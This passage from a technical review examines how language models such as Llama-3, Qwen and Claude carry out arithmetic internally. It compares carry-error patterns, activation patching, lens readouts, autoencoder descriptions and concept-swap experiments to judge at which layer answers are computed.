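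The lookahead rule produces an error pattern similar to the one Wen and colleagues found, which makes their pattern less decisive evidence. For three numbers, the rule implies an error rate of about 40% when the potential is within 0.1 of a whole number, 10% or less when it is between 0.1 and 0.2 away, and zero beyond that. The noise model and the lookahead rule differ mainly in the shape of the error peaks. The noise model predicts that the error rate falls from 50% at the whole number to 2% at a distance of 0.1, while the lookahead rule predicts a nearly constant rate over that range.

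The lookahead rule also comes closer than noise does to the total number of errors. With noise of the fitted size, $\sigma = 0.05$, about 4% of carries would go wrong, and Qwen3-4B would get roughly 70% of its long answers completely right if the errors were independent. The lookahead rule gets 10% of carries wrong, so under the same assumption roughly 40% of the answers would be right. Qwen3-4B got 28% right. Some of its errors have nothing to do with carries, but the fitted noise seems too small to explain most of them.

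### Larger and newer models

Errors of this kind also occur in much larger models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from several companies to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums for each length. They looked for what they call close carry errors, in which the first wrong digit is one too high when the column to its right totals 9, or one too low when that column totals 10.

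Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers, as if one had been shifted by a few places. Together, the two types accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

These results can't distinguish the lookahead rule from the carry potential, because the column totals include the incoming carry. The tens column totals 10 in both 147 + 255, where its raw sum is 9 and it receives a carry, and 150 + 250, where its raw sum is 10 and it receives none. The lookahead rule predicts errors only in sums like 147 + 255, while the carry potential predicts them in both. Bie and colleagues could separate the two cases by sorting their existing answers by raw sum.

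They also found that close carry errors are largely consistent with a fixed chance of failure, $p$, at each close carry, so a sum with $n$ close carries would be correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. Either account could produce this pattern. For models that reason before they answer, the errors may also arise in the reasoning rather than in the state that produces the final digit.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested a newer open model, Olmo-3-7B, on sums of two numbers with up to six digits. Probes could decode carries at the last token of the prompt. But the study trained the probes on fewer than 200 problems and averaged their accuracy over all columns. With two numbers, the next column alone is enough to predict about 95% of carries correctly, so this result doesn't show a longer lookahead either.

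More surprisingly, three successive versions of the model got 96.8% to 100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits merely suggested a carry without forming a long chain.

Some long chains should be hard under both accounts. In 9999 + 1, the column next to the leading digit has a raw sum of 9, and the potential is exactly 1. This problem appears in both the test set and the fine-tuning data, so the model may remember such regular cases. The accuracy figures also combine prompts that asked for only the answer with prompts that asked for written reasoning. The latter let a model work through the columns from right to left.

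The study also tested answers written with the units digit first, which makes lookahead unnecessary. If lookahead were the main obstacle, accuracy should have risen. In the final version of the model, it fell from 85.9% to 56.9%, although the two figures come from different sets of sums. The training data contains few numbers written backwards, so the unfamiliar format could have outweighed any benefit.

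## What interventions show about when the answer is computed

Activation patching can show that a model's later layers use what a hidden state contains, which neither a probe nor a lens can do. But a successful patch doesn't prove that the state contains a finished answer. Suppose researchers copy Llama-3's hidden state at the last position from a run on 147 + 255 into a run on 231 + 124, and the model then writes 402. The state may have held 402, or only 147 and 255, which the later layers added.

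### From the operands to the last position

Stolfo et al. (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation*, changed the activations of individual components and measured the effect on the model's predictions to work out the broad order of the computation. They found that attention carries information about the problem from early layers in the middle of the prompt to the last position, where a set of MLPs turns it into information about the result.

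*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) located the handover in Llama-3-8B, using addition problems whose three-digit answers the model writes as one token. Yan paired problems that the model answered correctly and copied states from one run into the other. A trial counted as a success only if the model then wrote the exact answer to the problem the states came from.

| States replaced | Layers 0–16 | Layers 17–32 |
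|---|---|---|
| Last position only | 0% | 100% |
| All other positions | about 99% | about 0% |

Switching off attention gave a matching result. The model still solved at least 99.9% of the sums it normally solves when attention was off from layer 18 onwards, but almost none when it was off from layer 17 onwards. (One sentence in the paper puts this boundary a layer earlier than the table does.) Earlier patching on Llama 3 8B showed the operands arriving at layers 15 and 16, and the one-layer difference between the two results may only reflect whether the count starts at zero or one.

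Yan calls this layer the "result-writing boundary", but the test can't show that the state already contains the result. Copying the state at layer 16 fails because attention in layer 17 still brings in information from the original operands. Copying it at layer 17 succeeds because no more of that information reaches the last position. We would therefore expect the same jump from 0% to 100% if the last of the operand information arrived at layer 17 and the MLPs in the remaining 15 layers did much of the addition.

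Yan's 2025 study of the instruction-tuned model found the complete answer with the logit lens only at layers 23 to 31. Patching whole states doesn't show how much of that delay occurs because the model is still calculating and how much occurs because the lens fails to decode a finished answer.

### Averaging out the operands

Researchers can separate an answer from its operands by averaging the states from many problems that share the answer, such as 147 + 255, 300 + 102 and 11 + 391 for 402. Because the operands differ, most of what encodes them averages out, while whatever encodes 402 remains.

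Averaging doesn't remove all information about the operands if the model represents a number's size along a line. The two operands of every such sum have a mean of 201, so the averaged state would represent 201 and 201, which later layers could still add to get 402. Digits represented on a circle cancel much better, because the operands' units digits are spread almost evenly around it. An averaged state may therefore still contain the operands' rough size, but very little about their exact digits.

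Yan used averages to edit individual digits of the result. To change 423 to 453, for example, Yan found the direction that separates sums in the 400s with a 2 in the tens place from the other sums in the 400s, and then found the same kind of direction for a 5. Yan subtracted the first direction from the state at the last position, added the second, and let the remaining layers run. The edit counted as a success only if the model wrote exactly 453.

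These edits worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit as the sum being edited, but mostly failed when the hundreds digit was different. Rotating the directions to fit the new hundreds digit restored most of the success, while a random rotation didn't. The directions also worked on two of three rewordings of the prompt, but did markedly worse on the third.

The dependence on neighbouring digits grew with depth. For the sum of the units digits, directions found with different tens digits had an average cosine of 0.94 at layer 17 and 0.41 at layer 28. This makes sense for a model that must finally choose one token for the whole number. The dependence also makes a failed edit harder to interpret, because a direction that encodes a digit correctly in one sum may not do so in another.

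### Multiplication in Qwen 2.5 7B

Joshua Batson, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team and a co-author of the Jacobian lens paper, tried three kinds of patch on multiplication. He described them in a comment under a May 2026 post on LessWrong about Qwen 2.5 7B, a 28-layer model that writes one digit per token. His prompts had the form "For example, 7x24=168". He saved the states at "=" and at the answer digits for a large table of problems, then inserted states for a different answer in one of three ways:

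- **Single-prompt swap:** the states from one arbitrary problem with that answer.
- **Full-output average:** the average states over all problems with exactly that answer, with a separate vector for "=" and for each of the first two digits.
- **Per-digit average:** the average state over all problems with a given digit in a given place.

At layer 20, the inserted states rarely made the model write the new answer. Their effect grew over layers 22 to 24 and reached full strength by layer 24. The rate of growth depended on the operand, the digit and the kind of patch. The logit lens readout had barely begun to change by layer 24.

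With four layers left, the next digit is therefore practically settled, but the output head can't yet decode it. Wen and colleagues found a similar delay between probes and the lens in Qwen3-4B. Batson's result is stronger evidence that the lens detects the answer late, because it relies on the model's own layers to read the state rather than on a classifier trained on the correct digits. He adds that a change of coordinates might make the finished answer visible at layer 24, which a tuned lens could test.

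The single-prompt swap has the same weakness as Yan's patches, since the inserted states may carry the operands. The full-output average reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Only seven pairs of numbers below 100 multiply to 168, such as 7 × 24 and 12 × 14, so their average may still contain a good deal of information about the factors. The per-digit average is the strictest of the three because thousands of different problems can have a 6 in the tens place. Batson gives one range of layers for all three, which suggests that the model has computed the digit soon after the information from the operands stops mattering.

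The model may have computed part of the answer by layer 20 despite the weak effect there, because later attention layers could still bring in information from the original problem and override a partial result. The test inserts each digit's state at the position where the model outputs that digit, so it shows when the 6 of 168 is ready after the model has written the 1, but not whether the model had already computed the 6 at "=".

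This was an informal test on one model, and no peer-reviewed study seems to have repeated it. The nearest peer-reviewed result, published at EMNLP 2025, is that the restricted version of Llama-3-8B described earlier needed only two layers of attention to bring the operands to the last position. This supports Yan's timing for addition. But those layers are about halfway through Llama, while Batson's patches take effect about four-fifths of the way through Qwen. The models and tasks differ too much for this difference to count as a contradiction.

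### Describing a state in words

The LessWrong post studied layer 20 with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one translates a hidden state into text and the other translates the text back into a state. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them when the reconstructed state resembles the original. Anthropic provides such a pair for layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B.

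For 7 × 24, the text at each step mentioned a different problem whose stated answer had the right digit in the right place. For example, when Qwen was about to write the 6 of 168, the text mentioned 2 × 8 = 16. Across the problems tested, the digits matched 90.5% of the time, compared with 15% for shuffled pairs.

That seems to conflict with Batson's finding that the answer has little causal effect at layer 20. But the translating model can multiply too, so it may finish a calculation that Qwen has only begun. After Batson's comment, the author trained a linear probe, which predicted the correct digit 50.8% of the time at layer 20 and included it in its top three predictions 90% of the time. The author concluded that the translating model does some of the arithmetic itself. This is plausible, though a linear probe could also miss a digit that the state encodes non-linearly.

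Even 50.8% may overstate how much of the calculation Qwen has done. The probe's confidence was about as high at layer 5, where Batson doubts that the model has done any multiplication. He suspects that attention has only spread information about the operands by then. Such information helps a probe a lot, because a product is even if either factor is even, and ends in 0 if either factor does. With random digits, the last digit of one factor alone is enough to guess the product's last digit correctly 27% of the time.

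The author also examined 137 steps at which Qwen wrote a wrong digit. That wrong digit appeared in the text for 88 of them, and the correct digit for only one. If the translating model had worked out the product correctly on its own, the correct digit would have appeared far more often. The text therefore reflects Qwen's calculation, including its mistakes.

This doesn't show that Qwen had finished the calculation by layer 20. The translating model began as a copy of Qwen, so it could make the same mistake when continuing from the same partial result. The count also includes steps that came after an earlier wrong digit, which makes it harder to say where each error began.

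As a causal test, the author replaced every 6 in the text with a 7, translated the text back into a state and inserted that state at layer 20. Qwen wrote the intended digit only about 5% of the time. When the author amplified the edit, the output usually broke down before it changed to the new digit.

The failure is consistent with Batson's patches, but it could also have occurred because the second translator can't turn edited text into a valid state. One check would be to translate the unedited text from another problem into a state and insert that instead. If this also failed at layer 20 while Batson's direct patches succeeded at layer 24, the difference in layers could still explain some or all of the failure. Repeating both tests at layer 24 would be better, but the author had an autoencoder only for layer 20.

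Broken output is a general problem with interventions. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, guards against it by counting a changed answer only if the two permitted answers keep a combined probability of at least 0.30. It also uses a graded measure,

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

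where LD is the difference between the logits of the two answers, the base is the run that receives the state, and the donor is the run that supplies it. If the new answer trails by 6 in the base run, leads by 6 in the donor run and draws level after the patch, $R$ is 0.5. A measure like this could reveal a partial effect at layer 20 that a count of changed digits would miss.

### Swapping intermediate results in Claude

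Replacing a whole state changes everything it contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a narrower intervention that exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the state alone. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the Jacobian lens directions for the old and new tokens. The state's coordinates along them are $c = V^{\dagger} h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The new state is

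$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates.

In the clearest example outside arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

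The swap could succeed merely because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared it with swapping the answers directly. If that explanation were right, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The swap of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier, so the model was probably still using that word to compute the answer.

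They also swapped numbers inside the earlier calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49, this time on Sonnet 4.5.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Becomes the top prediction |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Becomes the top prediction |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Becomes the top prediction |
| Another number for 7 | Depends on the number | More probable, but 49 still ranks first |
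| Another number for 4 or 17 | Depends on the number | Almost none |

The first two rows are the best evidence here that a model calculates with an intermediate value. The same number, 63, leads to 133 when it replaces 21 and to 70 when it replaces 42. The later layers must be doing the correct remaining operations on whichever value they receive, because a swap that only made certain numbers more likely in the output would not produce this difference.

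Because swapping 4 or 17 had no effect, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the part of the state that the lens covers. But they made the swaps only in the upper half of the layers, and the model may have added the operands, or moved them to the last position in another form, before those layers.

The same explanation might apply to the larger test, which swapped words that appear in the prompt. At normal strength, swapping countries gave the intended answer in 42 of 48 trials, while swapping number words gave it in none of 48. The model may represent numbers it reads differently from numbers it computes, but one worked example is too little to establish this.

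To test timing in Opus 4.5, they averaged the model's state over prompts in which an intermediate result had a new value, subtracted the average for its true value, and added the difference at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer only at about 71% of the model's depth. Changing 42 altered it at about 79%, and changing 49 altered it only in the last few layers.

The patch for 21 has no effect at later layers, presumably because the model has already used the number to compute 42. The results therefore show both when each value starts to matter and when it stops. Whole-state patches can't show when a value stops mattering, because a state copied from a later layer also carries everything the model has computed from that value.

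These depths match the ones at which the Jacobian lens shows 21, 42 and 49, whereas in Qwen the logit lens gave later depths than the patches did. This may be because the Jacobian lens is better at showing when the model starts using a value. But the two comparisons also used different models and tasks, and nobody seems to have run patches and both lenses on the same arithmetic problems.

### Other routes to the same answer

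A patch that works at one layer identifies one place from which the model can produce the answer, but there may be others. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues this about factual recall, and some experiments with numbers suggest the same.

In the line-length task described earlier, Sonnet 4.5 reports that a line has 46 characters. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped each lens direction for a number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties, the reported length changed to 65. The swap didn't change where the model broke the line when it continued the passage, so the model must use another representation of the length for line breaks. A researcher who had tested only the line breaks might have concluded that the model doesn't use those number directions at all.

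Positions before the last one can matter until late in the network. When Ye and colleagues first patched Gemma-2 9B on sums with an extra one added, they found effects in layers 32, 36 and 39 at the final "=". They also found effects in layers 35 and 38 at the answers to the worked examples in the prompt, which patching only the last position would have missed.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used probes to decode carries from Olmo-3-7B, but a patch meant to change one answer digit made the intended digit the preferred one in only 42.2% of cases and never produced the complete predicted answer. The other digits stayed the same in 92.2% of cases, so the patch was weak rather than destructive. The study suggests that the mechanism may span several tokens or layers, or depend on non-linear features. It is still unclear whether the model uses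 the carries that the probes found.

The calculation may also not finish at any single layer. Gurnee and colleagues examined features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP using many units, each rarely active. In two-digit addition, one feature responds when either operand ends in 80 to 85, and another when the sum ends in 95. A third responds when both operands fall within certain ranges and raises the scores of sums that are roughly right.

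Researchers call such a collection of narrow rules a "bag of heuristics". If a model combines many of these rules over several layers, support for the correct digit grows gradually, and a patch should become effective over a range of layers, as Batson's did.
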